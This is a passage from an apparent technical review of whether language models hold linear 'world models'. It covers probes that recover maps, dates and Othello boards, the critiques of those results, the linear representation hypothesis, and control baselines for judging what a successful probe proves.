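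For the 70B model, holding out a whole country from the probe's training data raised the average error from 0.071 to 0.164, which is still far better than chance. Holding out American states raised it from 0.121 to 0.188. Holding out a borough of New York raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, which is close to guessing, so the probes there had learned little more than which borough a place was in.

Plots of the held-out countries showed that the probe usually put them in the right direction from the centre of the data but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has a map in its own coordinates, and that the probe memorizes how to convert these into latitude and longitude. They also concede that it doesn't rule out the probe using labels shared by several countries. If the model had a direction in its activations for "Nordic" or "Spanish-speaking", a probe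 could put Norway near Sweden, or Peru near Ecuador, even if the model didn't represent distance any more finely.

The results for dates held up much better. Leaving out a century of historical figures raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119, and leaving out a decade of songs, films and books raised it from 0.105 to 0.122. This test is easier because most held-out centuries lie between two others on a single line, but the results are still hard to explain if the model stores each century as an unrelated label.

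Leaving a whole type of place, such as natural landmarks, out of the probe's training data raised the error on the world dataset only from 0.113 to 0.147, averaged over the types. Llama-2 therefore seems to encode the locations of cities and lakes in roughly the same directions.

### How much the paper claimed

In the first version of their paper, from October 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models". In the later version, they say that the models "possess basic ingredients of a world model". They add that representations of space and time are not in themselves a dynamic causal world model, and that they "conjecture, but do not show" that such a model is built on these representations.

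The later wording fits the experiments better. In terms of Andreas's comparison with models of the solar system, the probes recovered a map, but the experiments did not test whether Llama-2 can work out what would happen if something on it changed.

### Cities in the Atlantic

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus sharply criticized the first version of the paper. He had little doubt about the results, but he objected that something in a model can correlate with location without representing it. As evidence, he pointed to the paper's world map, which places dozens of North American cities far out in the Atlantic.

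But the dots on the map are the probe's predictions, and a linear probe can make this kind of mistake even when the model has good information. A least-squares fit pulls uncertain predictions towards the average. Suppose that R² for longitude is 0.911 and that the average longitude in the data is that of Greenwich. Places as far west as New York, at 74 degrees, will then be predicted on average at about 67 degrees west, roughly 9% too close to Greenwich. For New York, that is a point in the ocean more than 500 km east of the city. Ordinary scatter will put some places much farther out.

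This explains the misplaced dots, but it doesn't show that the model has more accurate information about where those places are. One way to find out is to ask the model directly. The blog post *how does a blind model see the earth* asked chat models whether each point on a grid of coordinates was land or water, then plotted the answers as a map. Small models produced smooth blobs in place of continents. Willison (2025), in *How Does A Blind Model See The Earth?*, picked out Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as one of the better results. These maps come from newer models' answers, so they aren't evidence about Llama-2's activations, but they avoid the distortion that a probe adds.

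Davis had another complaint about the map, which was that longitude runs from −180 to 180 degrees with no sign that the two ends meet. Two islands on either side of the 180th meridian may be neighbours, yet the map puts them at opposite edges. The scale was Gurnee and Tegmark's choice, however, and a weighted sum can't wrap around. One can instead ask the probe for a position on a globe of radius 1:

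x = cos(latitude) × cos(longitude)
y = cos(latitude) × sin(longitude)
z = sin(latitude)

Points on the equator at 179° east and 179° west differ by 358 on Davis's scale but are only 0.035 apart on a globe of radius 1. In the LessWrong post *There is a globe in your LLM*, jacob_drori (2024) fitted linear probes for x, y and z coordinates and found that they could also recover the globe.

So the missing wrap is no evidence that the model represents the Earth as flat, and the globe isn't strong evidence that it doesn't. Probes can find both a flat map and a globe in the same space of thousands of dimensions, and neither probe shows which, if either, the model uses.

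### Geography from word counts

Marcus also said the finding was old. A 2009 study by Louwerse and Zwaan had recovered rough geography with latent semantic analysis, which compresses a table of how often each word appears in each document. A 2017 study had done so with several other techniques. Marcus wrote that a large language model isn't needed to discover that Dallas and Austin appear together in sentences about Texas. In *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, a review of the paper, Ruder made a similar point more gently, finding the result unsurprising given earlier work on word embeddings and small models and asking for comparisons with those systems.

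Counts of how often place names appear together can contain a map, because pairwise relations are enough to fix a layout. Suppose towns are mentioned together less often the farther apart they are. If texts mention A and B together as often as B and C, and A and C much less often, then B must lie between A and C. With enough towns, such comparisons determine the whole arrangement except for which way is north. A probe can supply that orientation from a few known coordinates.

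Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, turned this idea into mathematics. They start from statistics in which the frequency of two words appearing together depends only on the distance between the things they name, wherever those things are. They prove that this symmetry determines the geometry of word embeddings, and use it to explain why linear probes can read latitude and longitude. Their predictions also matched large language models. (*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries.)

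The geometry is also robust. Months form a circle instead of a map, and the circle survived even when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months together. They prove that this is expected if a hidden variable, such as the season, governs the statistics. "January" and "February" both occur near "snow", so a model can learn that they are close without seeing them in the same sentence.

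*World Properties without World Models* (2026) found less obvious clues to location in older systems' word embeddings for the places in Gurnee and Tegmark's data. The names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", and those of western places were closer to words tied to American universities and cities, such as "purdue" and "anaheim". A place name's closeness to a single word correlated with the place's coordinates at up to 0.45. A probe could add up many such associations, much as it could add up country labels.

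Gurnee and Tegmark reply that the earlier studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. This is a fair defence of the scale and precision of their map, but it does little to support the claim that the map goes beyond statistics. On that claim, the two sides seem to be addressing different questions. A model trained only on text can learn a map only from text statistics, but that map can still be accurate. However, if much simpler systems also have a rough map, finding one in a large language model is weak evidence that the model does anything those systems can't.

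### Does the model use its map?

Davis's best objection was that the model probably doesn't use the map that the probe finds. Davis suggested asking the model for the distance between a city that the probe wrongly puts in the Atlantic and one that it places correctly. If the answer doesn't reflect the wrong position, the model isn't using this map. Davis was willing to bet at very long odds that the answer wouldn't reflect the wrong position.

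He would probably win the bet, but that wouldn't prove that the model doesn't use its map. If the error comes from the probe, a model that used its own map perfectly would also give an answer that didn't reflect the wrong position. A fairer test would edit the location in the activations and check whether the model's stated distances changed to match.

Gurnee and Tegmark intervened on single neurons instead. They searched for neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe's, and found some that each closely tracked location or date on its own. In Llama-2-7B, they set one time neuron to a range of values while the model completed sentences saying that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19". The predicted decade changed in all three cases.

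The evidence for space is weaker. Switching off one space neuron worsened the model's predictions most in passages about climate, often where the next token was a code for a type of tropical climate. Switching off another worsened them most where the next word was usually "Europe". These neurons help the model predict text about places, but a neuron for "tropical" or "in Europe" could have the same effects without encoding coordinates.

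*More than Correlation* (2023) tried to fill this gap using DeBERTa, an older language model. The distances between DeBERTa's activations for city names correlated strongly with the real distances between the cities. Editing these spatial representations changed the model's output, including its predictions of which country a city is in, which suggests that the model uses them. But a model could name the right country from a country label alone, so the result doesn't settle Davis's question of whether the model reasons with distances.

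### Objects in a described scene

A model can memorize where a city is, but keeping track of objects in a scene is harder in one way, because their positions change from one text to the next. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) studied this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a fairly small model trained on ordinary text and then to follow instructions. The test sentences described where one household object was relative to another, as in "The cup is above the table", using 61 object names and six relations: above, below, left, right, in front and behind.

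Linear probes identified the relation with near-perfect accuracy at each of the three layers tested. This result isn't impressive by itself, because the sentence states the relation outright and the probe may only be detecting the word "above".

If the model had something like a three-dimensional space, the vectors for "above" and "below" should point in opposite directions, and the vector for "above and to the right" should be close to the sum of the vectors for "above" and "right". This was only partly true in the full space of 3,072 activations. At layer 24, "left" and "right" came within about 15 degrees of being exact opposites, but "above" and "below" were 63 degrees off and "in front" and "behind" were 84 degrees off. The sums differed from the vectors for the combined relations by about 67 degrees on average.

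The directions matched ordinary space much better when Tehenan and colleagues kept only the few dimensions in which the relations varied most. All three pairs were then within about 12 degrees of opposite, and the sums for flat diagonals were off by only 6 degrees on average. For diagonals that used all three spatial dimensions, the errors ranged from 4 to 34 degrees. So the model's representations of these words contain a small subspace that resembles ordinary space, along with a great deal of other information.

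Tehenan and colleagues also added the vector for a direction to the activation at the last token, then asked the model where the object was. Over 100 trials for each relation, the answer matched the added direction every time for "above", "below" and "left", 79 times for "right", 62 times for "in front of" and only 5 times for "behind". The overall rate was 74.3%. They suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it is spread over several tokens. That can't fully explain the results, because "behind" is a single word and did far worse.

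The added vector might succeed just by making the model more likely to say "above", without moving the object in any internal scene, because the test counts an answer as correct if it contains the right word. A better test would ask which object a drip from the ceiling would hit first, because the answer depends on the objects' positions but doesn't include a position word like "above".

Results are less clear on harder tasks. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) probed language models while they reasoned about spatial relations and carried out spatial instructions. The best R² was only 0.37 to 0.40. Replacing activations in the middle layers reliably shifted the models' answers, but the spatial representations were fragile, short-lived and only weakly connected to the models' decisions.

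### A city learned from distances

None of these studies controlled the text its models were trained on. Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025) did so in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* by inventing a city that measured 100 km by 100 km and contained 1,024 places with arbitrary names. They continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B, a text model with half a billion parameters, on sentences that gave the distance and compass bearing from one place to another but never gave coordinates.

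After training on 80% of the pairs, the model predicted distances for the remaining pairs with an average error of 0.11%, and bearings with an error of 0.79%. Probes could also recover the coordinates of places they had not been fitted on. A nonlinear probe was off by 1.18 km on average and a linear one by 4.99 km. Before this training, even the nonlinear probe was off by 39 km.

The linear probe's R² was still 0.97 for one coordinate and 0.99 for the other, so the map is close to linear. The comparison may even understate how well a linear probe can do, because Xia and colleagues used plain linear regression without the penalty on large weights. Fitting about 900 weights per coordinate to about 920 places this way risks overfitting.

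The model could also use this knowledge. After further training on a new kind of question, whether a place lies inside a given circle or triangle, it was right about 97% of the time for places that had not appeared in the training questions. Davis had asked for this sort of downstream use, although the model needed extra training to do it.

Another of their experiments suggests that good answers aren't enough to infer a map. They trained a second copy only on questions and answers, counting only the answers towards the training objective. It predicted distances even more accurately, with an error of 0.003%, but the nonlinear probe's error was 23 km. Xia and colleagues conclude that a model doesn't strictly need a well-organized layout of individual places to get their relations right. The copy might have kept the information elsewhere, since they probed only the final activations for each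 name.

Xia and colleagues also report that the training destroyed the model's general language abilities, so it is more like Othello-GPT than a general language model such as Llama-2.

The researchers then trained the model on the shortest routes between places. A nonlinear probe could follow its position along a route to within about 3 km, while a linear probe was off by almost 19 km. The model gave exactly the right route for 84% of pairs of places whose connecting route it had never seen. But when the researchers replaced one road in a route with a different one, as if the traveller had taken a wrong turn, the model picked a valid next road in only 12% of cases. It recovered better at junctions where many of its training routes had turned.

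## Why are the representations linear, and where does linearity fail?

Weighted sums of activations recovered an Othello board and a rough map of the Earth, although nobody designed the networks to store facts in that form. A network could in principle store facts in a form that only a nonlinear probe could recover. This often doesn't happen, partly because the last step of a language model, the unembedding, is linear.

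### The last step

The unembedding holds one vector for each word (strictly, each token). To score a word, the model takes the dot product of that vector, u, with the final activation, h: it multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

P(word) = exp(h · u_word) / (the sum of exp(h · u) over all words)

The sum at the bottom is the same for every word, so it cancels when one compares two of them:

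log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (u_queen − u_king)

The left side is the log-odds of "queen" over "king". The right side is a weighted sum of the activations, which is the form of a linear probe.

Suppose activations have only two numbers, and the vectors for "king" and "queen" are (2, 0) and (1, 2). After the words "Long live the", the final activation is (2, 0.5). The score is 4 for "king" and 3 for "queen", so the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are −1, and "king" is about 2.7 times as likely. Adding (0, 1) to the activation raises the log-odds by 2, to +1, which makes "queen" about 2.7 times as likely. Adding (0, 1) to any other activation would also raise the log-odds by 2.

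By the last layer, whatever separates two candidate next words has to be linear, because the model has no other way to make one more likely than the other. But this doesn't guarantee that a concept such as gender has a single direction. The difference between "king" and "queen" could point in a different direction from the difference between "man" and "woman".

### Three versions of the hypothesis

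Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, worked out what follows if the directions do agree. They separate three claims that researchers make under the same name:

- **Subspace:** word pairs that differ in only one concept, such as king/queen and man/woman, all differ in the same direction.
- **Measurement:** a linear probe can read the concept from the activation.
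- **Intervention:** adding a vector to the activation changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

If the word vectors satisfy the first claim, the second provably follows. The log-odds for every such pair are then αh · g, where g is the shared direction and α is a positive number that depends on the pair. g isolates gender better than a direction from an ordinary probe, because it comes from pairs of words that differ only in gender. If the French text in a probe's training data were mostly about men, the probe could learn to treat French as a sign of maleness.

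Editing needs a different vector. It should raise the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of the French "roi" over "king". Its dot product with the gender direction must therefore be positive, and its dot product with the direction of any concept that can vary independently must be zero. Park and colleagues derive a formula for it:

edit = C⁻¹g

Here C is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, which records how their entries vary together across the vocabulary. The formula relates the three versions, but it assumes that knowing about one such concept tells you little about another. For example, learning that a word picked at random from the vocabulary is French should reveal little about whether it refers to a man or a woman.

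They tested this on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 with 27 concepts, including plurals, verb forms and pairs of languages. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the differences between paired words lined up much better than those between random words. As they strengthened the gender edit after "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five.

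Another of their findings, that the directions of unrelated concepts are nearly at right angles under their formula, now looks less informative. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that such right angles appear practically everywhere, even where they shouldn't, and Lee and colleagues note that random directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly at right angles. The objection also applies to a follow-up by Park and three co-authors, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, which extends the definitions to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "animal".

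### Why training would line the pairs up

None of this explains why a model would learn parallel differences. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, offer an explanation based on a simplified picture of language in which each word corresponds to its own list of yes-or-no concepts. A context settles some of these concepts and leaves the rest open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but not whether it is male or female.

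Some contexts leave gender open. If the odds of female over male were the same in all of them, the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" would have the same dot product with each context's activation as the difference between those for "woman" and "man". Two difference vectors with this property can differ only in directions that none of these contexts uses, so they are parallel within the space these contexts span. However, the condition is very strict. In real text, the odds depend heavily on the context, and Jiang and colleagues don't think this explanation is enough.

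Their second explanation concerns contexts that settle the concept. If a context has established that the ruler is a woman, the probability of "king" should be zero. The formula for the probabilities can approach zero but never reach it, so training keeps pushing the log-odds further in the same direction. Jiang and colleagues show that part of this problem amounts to sorting contexts into two classes, and gradient descent on such problems is known to settle on the direction that separates the classes by the widest margin. Since that direction depends on the contexts and not on the pair of words, king/queen and man/woman get the same direction. Under further assumptions about the starting values, the directions for reading and editing also converge.

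These theorems cover only one piece of the training problem, so Jiang and colleagues also simulated the whole problem with three to seven concepts. Directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97, where 1 means exactly parallel. Directions in Llama-2 matched much less closely, though they still matched better for related concepts than for unrelated ones.

The simplified model is essentially a lookup table and contains no transformer. Each context has its own list of numbers, which training adjusts. Linear directions still appear, so Jiang and colleagues conclude that linearity comes from learning the probabilities and not from a particular architecture.

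### How linear does a concept become?

Jiang and colleagues' theorems describe the limit of infinite training, where alignment is perfect. Training of real networks often stops well before that limit, and their alignment can rise and then fall. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) gives exact solutions for the whole course of training in a very simple case.

Their data have two concepts, shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). Subtracting the average activation for red circles from the average for red squares gives a direction for shape. Doing the same with the blue examples gives a second direction. The alignment, a, is the cosine similarity between the two.

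To make the problem solvable, Yang and colleagues assume a two-layer network with no nonlinear steps, which learns by minimizing squared error instead of by predicting tokens. They assume that the output layer is always at its best setting for the layer below. They also assume symmetric data, so that swapping the labels "square" and "circle", or "red" and "blue", leaves the statistics unchanged. The alignment at the end of training is then

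a = (1 − √(n_in × n_out)) / (1 + √(n_in × n_out))

Each n measures how strongly the data depend on particular combinations of shape and colour, compared with how strongly they depend on shape alone. n_in describes the inputs and n_out the target outputs. If n_in is 0.25 and n_out is 0.16, the square root of their product is 0.2 and the alignment is 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67, so the two directions are 48 degrees apart. If either n is zero, the alignment is perfect.

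In this model, how linear a concept becomes depends on the data and on the network's initial weights. A network that starts with very small weights can reach almost perfect alignment and stay there for a long time before the alignment declines. Depth improves the final alignment if the targets are more linear than the inputs.

Yang and colleagues also extended the theory to very wide two-layer networks with two kinds of nonlinearity, and proved that neither can strengthen a positive alignment and that both generally weaken it. They tested this in Google's Gemma 4 by switching off the nonlinearity in the MLP just before the activations they measured. Alignment improved for all 18 bilingual concepts they tested, such as English versus Spanish, and probes became about one percentage point more accurate on average. The gain is small, but it is encouraging that a prediction based on so many assumptions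 held in a real language model.

### The middle layers

The proofs about the output formula apply only to the final activation, but probes and edits usually work best in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues, in their 2026 survey, consider the reason for this an open problem. They don't think anyone can yet explain why a feature is linear in one model, layer and dataset but not in another.

One suggestion, which its proponents call largely speculative, is that networks store information where later layers can easily retrieve it. A neuron in a later layer first takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, so it can read a fact stored as a direction in one step. This would explain why Othello-GPT represents the board linearly. The output formula doesn't require a linear representation of whose disc is on D5, because that fact is not itself a possible next move. But later neurons must combine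 that fact with others to work out which moves are legal.

Linearity may also depend on how often a fact appears in the training text. Lee and colleagues describe work by Merullo and others, who found that a relation tends to become linear when the things it connects often appear together in the training data. In earlier work that the survey cites, models had learned both countries' capitals and companies' chief executives well, but a linear formula captured only the first relation well. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't learned a fact.

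### Circles and curves

Some facts don't fit on a line. If Monday is 1 and Sunday is 7, the two days are as far apart as possible, although one follows the other. A circle solves this. Number the days k = 0 to 6 and give each one the coordinates

(cos(360° × k/7), sin(360° × k/7))

Moving forward by two days is then a rotation of about 103 degrees, whatever the starting day.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles for days of the week and months of the year in GPT-2 and in Mistral 7B, a larger language model. To check that these weren't just several simpler features side by side, they counted a feature as multidimensional only if it couldn't be split in either of two ways. The first is into roughly independent quantities, as latitude and longitude may be, and the second is into alternatives that never occur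 together, such as dog breeds.

Engels and colleagues then asked models to complete prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". At the token for the starting day, they moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average value. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activations with those from a prompt about the other day. When they tried points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answers indicated that the angle encoded the day. Times of day also fell in sensible places, with "very early on Monday" shifted towards Sunday. These results are good evidence that the models compute with these circles.

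Lee and colleagues list the circles among the counterexamples to the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis. That is right if "linear" means that every feature has one direction. But each circle lies in a plane, so it can still count as linear in the broader sense that Olah prefers, and Engels and colleagues agree. Yao and colleagues support the broader sense by pointing out that any reversible linear transformation of the activations maps planes to planes, just as it maps lines to lines.

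Recurrent networks, an older type of network, present a harder case for the hypothesis. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Csordás and others in which these networks represented a token's position in concentric layers, like those of an onion. No line or plane captures that arrangement. So far, though, the example comes from recurrent networks, not transformers.

Curves raise a different problem, because a linear probe can succeed on them without revealing that they are curved. Historical years lie along an open curve that bends through many dimensions. Karkada and colleagues show that the symmetry in word statistics behind their account of maps also produces a set of waves along the timeline, some slow and some fast. A linear probe can add these waves together to approximate the year itself, much as a Fourier series builds a straight line out of sines:

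x = 2(sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − …), for x between −π and π

The probe's dates become more precise as it uses more waves. They find that geography is represented in a similar way, with places arranged on a curved sheet. The recovered map may therefore be flat because of the probe, which is another reason not to conclude too much from the map's failure to wrap around at 180 degrees of longitude.

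### Directions that shift during a conversation

Researchers who fit a probe on one set of texts and use it on another assume that the direction it finds means the same thing in both. Lampinen, Li and colleagues tested this assumption on Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). They gave the model yes-or-no questions, each with an answer, and fitted a linear probe to tell whether the answer was true.

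The probe worked well on new questions until Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was opposite day and showed it a few reversed answers. Then its scores for true and false answers reversed. Perhaps the probe had only learned which answer the model was supposed to give. To guard against this, they refitted it with opposite-day examples in its training data, so that it had to distinguish true answers from false ones in both settings.

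The improved probe still failed in some longer conversations. In one, an AI discussed its own consciousness, and in another it talked about chakras and eventually described itself as a god. The researchers replayed both conversations as if Gemma had written them, though it had not. The probe's readings for basic science questions stayed roughly the same throughout, but its readings for questions about the conversation's topic reversed, so that it rated the false answers as more factual than the true ones. A science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect. Adding the same direction to the activations could also have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

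Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model may be playing a role set up by the conversation. If so, the direction might have a stable meaning that the researchers haven't identified, such as "what this character would assert". In Othello, similarly, anyone who took the "mine" direction to mean "black" would think its meaning kept changing. In either case, a probe that is accurate at the start of a conversation can be wrong by the end. The experiments concerned truth and ethics, so they don't show whether representations of places or game boards shift in the same way.

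### Easy to read, but not necessarily useful

If the training objective favours linear directions, finding one is better evidence about how a model stores a fact than about how well it reasons with that fact. Much simpler systems produce the same kind of order, as they do with geography. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* examines where language models place stars and other celestial objects. In five of seven models, the activations followed the pattern that the paper's theory predicts for points on a sphere. Classical word embeddings built from four public-domain astronomy books, about 131,000 tokens, showed a rougher version of this pattern, although building them involves no reasoning about the sky.

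The calendar tasks show that a language model can store a representation without being able to use it. GPT-2 has circles for both days and months, but it got only 8 of 49 day questions and 10 of 144 month questions right, when random guessing would get about 7 and 12. Mistral 7B, which also has the circles, got 31 and 125, and Meta's Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. The circle makes the calculation possible, but a later part of the network has to carry it out, and GPT-2 apparently lacks that part.

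A linear format can still help a model to generalize. Yang and colleagues show that the better aligned the directions for shape are across colours, the more accurately a probe trained only on red shapes will classify blue ones. A later layer of the network can benefit in much the same way. If "square" has the same direction in every colour, a layer that has learned to respond to red squares can respond to blue ones without further learning, as long as overlapping features don't interfere too much. But the linear format only extends existing responses to new combinations, so the network still has to learn a useful response first.

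## What does a successful linear probe prove?

An accurate linear probe shows that a fact can be read from a network's activations, but not that the network computed the fact or uses it, which is what researchers usually want to conclude. The probe has its own weights, trained on labelled examples, so it may have computed part of the fact itself. The fact may also have been easy to read from the input before the network processed it.

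### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can do by itself. They studied ELMo, a 2018 language model, using probes that sorted words into 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they created a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "dog" might count as an adverb in every sentence, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these labels. ELMo can't have learned labels that someone made up afterwards, so a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorizing its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

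| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The nonlinear probe's 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo, because the probe could learn the control task's arbitrary labels almost as well. The linear probe is more convincing, although it also memorized a lot. When Hewitt and Liang cut the nonlinear probe from 1,000 neurons to 10, its accuracy fell to 80.6% on the control task but barely changed on the real task.

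Selectivity can also show an effect of training that accuracy misses. Linear probes reached 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on a network with ELMo's word embeddings but untrained layers above them. Selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Individual words were harder to identify in the trained layer, so the probe probably relied more on grammatical information there.

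Some papers criticize control tasks, which assign random labels to words. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same label in a control task. The best strategy is therefore to memorize each word's label, which makes the task a poor imitation of language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompting method that scored 74.48% on a control task, even though other tests had suggested that it learned little by itself. The paper therefore questions whether accuracy on random labels measures only the probe's own ability to learn.

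A good control has to test for the specific shortcut that a probe might be taking. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would help it answer directly. Early activations helped more often than late ones, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting an activation's position in the reasoning. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

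A similar control for the map of the Earth would be to move each country to a random place, keeping its towns together, and fit the probe again. If the probe did about as well on the scrambled map, it would probably be relying on country labels.

### Why random networks score so well

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard statistical methods found brain activity that seemed to reflect the people's emotions. The 2025 paper describes similar false alarms in research on neural networks. In one test, linear probes used the activations of BERT, an older language model, to predict whether film reviews were positive. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

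Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain why this happens, using a classic result about random features. A random feature is a number computed from the input with randomly chosen settings, like the output of an untrained neuron. Suppose a fact equals the average of all possible features of some kind, each multiplied by a suitable weight. A network with d random neurons contains a sample of these features. A linear readout can compute the weighted average over the sample, which will be close to the full average, much as a poll of a thousand voters comes close to the result of an election.

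The number of features needed is at most

d = kK²R² / (t × p)

Here k is the number of facts, K is a limit on the size of each feature, and R measures how complicated the facts are as functions of the input. With this many features, there is a probability of at least 1 − p that some linear readout recovers all the facts with an average squared error of at most t. Doubling the number of features halves the guaranteed error. With enough random features, then, a linear probe can read almost any fact that depends smoothly on the input, even though the network has learned nothing.

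The number of features needed depends heavily on R. The owner of a disc after 30 moves of Othello depends on a long chain of flips, so R may be very large and 512 activations far too few. That would explain why probes did so much worse on untrained copies of Othello-GPT than on the trained network. The random-features result is a reason to compare probes on trained and untrained networks, and the board representation passes that test.

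### A stricter definition and three diagnostics

Kutluozen and colleagues propose a much stricter definition of a linear world model than the usual one. The facts must not only be readable from the activations but also account for most of the variation in them:

f(x) = Wz(x) + μ + r(x), where the average of ‖r(x)‖² is at most σ²‖W‖²

Here f(x) is the list of activations for input x, and z(x) is the list of facts, rescaled so that they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. W contains one direction for each fact, μ is a constant, and r(x) is the rest of the activations, which must be uncorrelated with the facts. ‖W‖² is the variance that the facts account for. If σ² is 0.1, the variance of r(x) is at most a tenth of ‖W‖².

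They suggest three diagnostics. The first, reverse predictivity, runs the probe backwards. An ordinary probe predicts the facts from the activations, and its score is the forward R². The reverse R² measures how well a linear formula can predict the activations from the facts. Suppose a network has 100 uncorrelated activations with equal variance, and two of them are the x and y coordinates of a ball. The forward R² is 1, because a probe can copy those two numbers. But a linear formula can't predict the other 98 activations from the coordinates, so the reverse R² is 0.02.

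The second diagnostic, spectral concentration, measures whether the directions in which the activations vary most are linear functions of the facts. The third tests whether a probe still works out of distribution.

Kutluozen and colleagues first tried these on a small simulation in which the facts were two numbers between −1 and 1. They passed the numbers through 256 fixed random waves and then through a small network. They left some copies of the network untrained and trained others so that a linear readout of their activations would recover the two numbers. In some of the trained copies, they also used weight decay, which penalizes large weights. For the out-of-distribution test, they fitted probes on points near the centre and tested them on points farther out. These are the results for networks with 1,024 activations:

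| Measure | Untrained | Trained | Trained with weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward R² | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reverse R² | about 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.71 | close to 1 | 1.00 |
| Out-of-distribution R² | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Forward R² can't distinguish these networks, and even the untrained one came close to 1 with only about 100 activations. Reverse R² separates them clearly. The other two diagnostics separate them less well at this size but work better on smaller networks. Weight decay makes a difference because it penalizes large weights, which are needed to read a fact from a direction with little variation. It therefore favors networks in which the facts account for more of the variation.

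Kutluozen and colleagues' tests on real models all concern vision. They made cartoon scenes with four people and two animals, and used linear probes to read the 12 coordinates that set the figures' positions. On DINOv3, a pretrained vision model, the forward R² was 0.91 and the reverse R² was 0.19, compared with 0.66 and 0.02 on an untrained copy. Twelve numbers can't account for everything in a model's activations, so they also calculated the highest possible reverse R². DINOv3 reached 31% of that maximum and the untrained copy 4%. Pretraining had clearly added structure, but much less than their definition requires.

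A high reverse R² doesn't prove that a model has learned anything either. On dSprites, a set of images of simple shapes, the untrained copy scored 0.61 and the pretrained DINOv3 scored 0.09, even though facts were easier to read from the pretrained model. When an image contains one shape on a plain background, the shape's position and size account for much of the variation in the pixels, so a random network that mostly passes the pixels along can score well.

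A low score can also mislead, because an accurate encoding may be curved. Suppose two activations represent the time of day as a point on a circle. They encode the time perfectly, but a linear formula that predicts the activations from the hours since midnight has an R² of only 0.30. If the formula uses the sine and cosine of the time's angle on the circle instead, the R² is 1. The circles for days of the week that Engels and colleagues found would have the same problem.

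Kutluozen and colleagues leave tests on Othello-GPT's board and Llama-2's map to future work. Llama-2 would almost certainly score low, since its activations for "Lyon" have to encode much more than two coordinates. But a low score wouldn't be evidence against the map, because a model can have a good map and still use most of its activations for other things. Kutluozen and colleagues don't expect general-purpose models to meet their definition. Othello-GPT has little to represent besides the board, so its score would be more informative.

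### Five criteria for a world model

The paper in which Li and colleagues defined a world model also contains criteria for ruling out trivial cases. They start from a diagram with two routes from the world to a simplified model of it. In Othello, the world is the game being played, and the model is a list of 64 labels, one for each square. The direct route is to look at the board and write down the labels. The indirect route is to record the moves, feed them to the network, stop at some layer, and apply a probe to the activations. The network contains a world model if both routes lead to the same labels:

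probe(layers(moves(game))) = labels(game)

Both the probe and the labelling have to be simple, since otherwise almost any network would qualify. In practice the two sides only need to match approximately. Othello-GPT meets this basic definition very well, and Llama-2's map of the Earth meets it roughly. Li and colleagues don't grade either one on all of their further criteria, but the experiments support these verdicts:

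| Criterion | Meaning | Othello-GPT's board | Llama-2's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | No equally simple formula reads the model from the input | Probably met for who owns each disc | Unclear |
| Emergent | No equally simple formula reads it from the output | Probably met | Untested |
| Causal | It determines some aspect of the output | Met | Weak evidence |
| Causally complete | It determines the whole output | Not met | Not met |
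| Local | It holds only for some inputs | Does not arise | Likely, but untested |

### Was the model already in the data?

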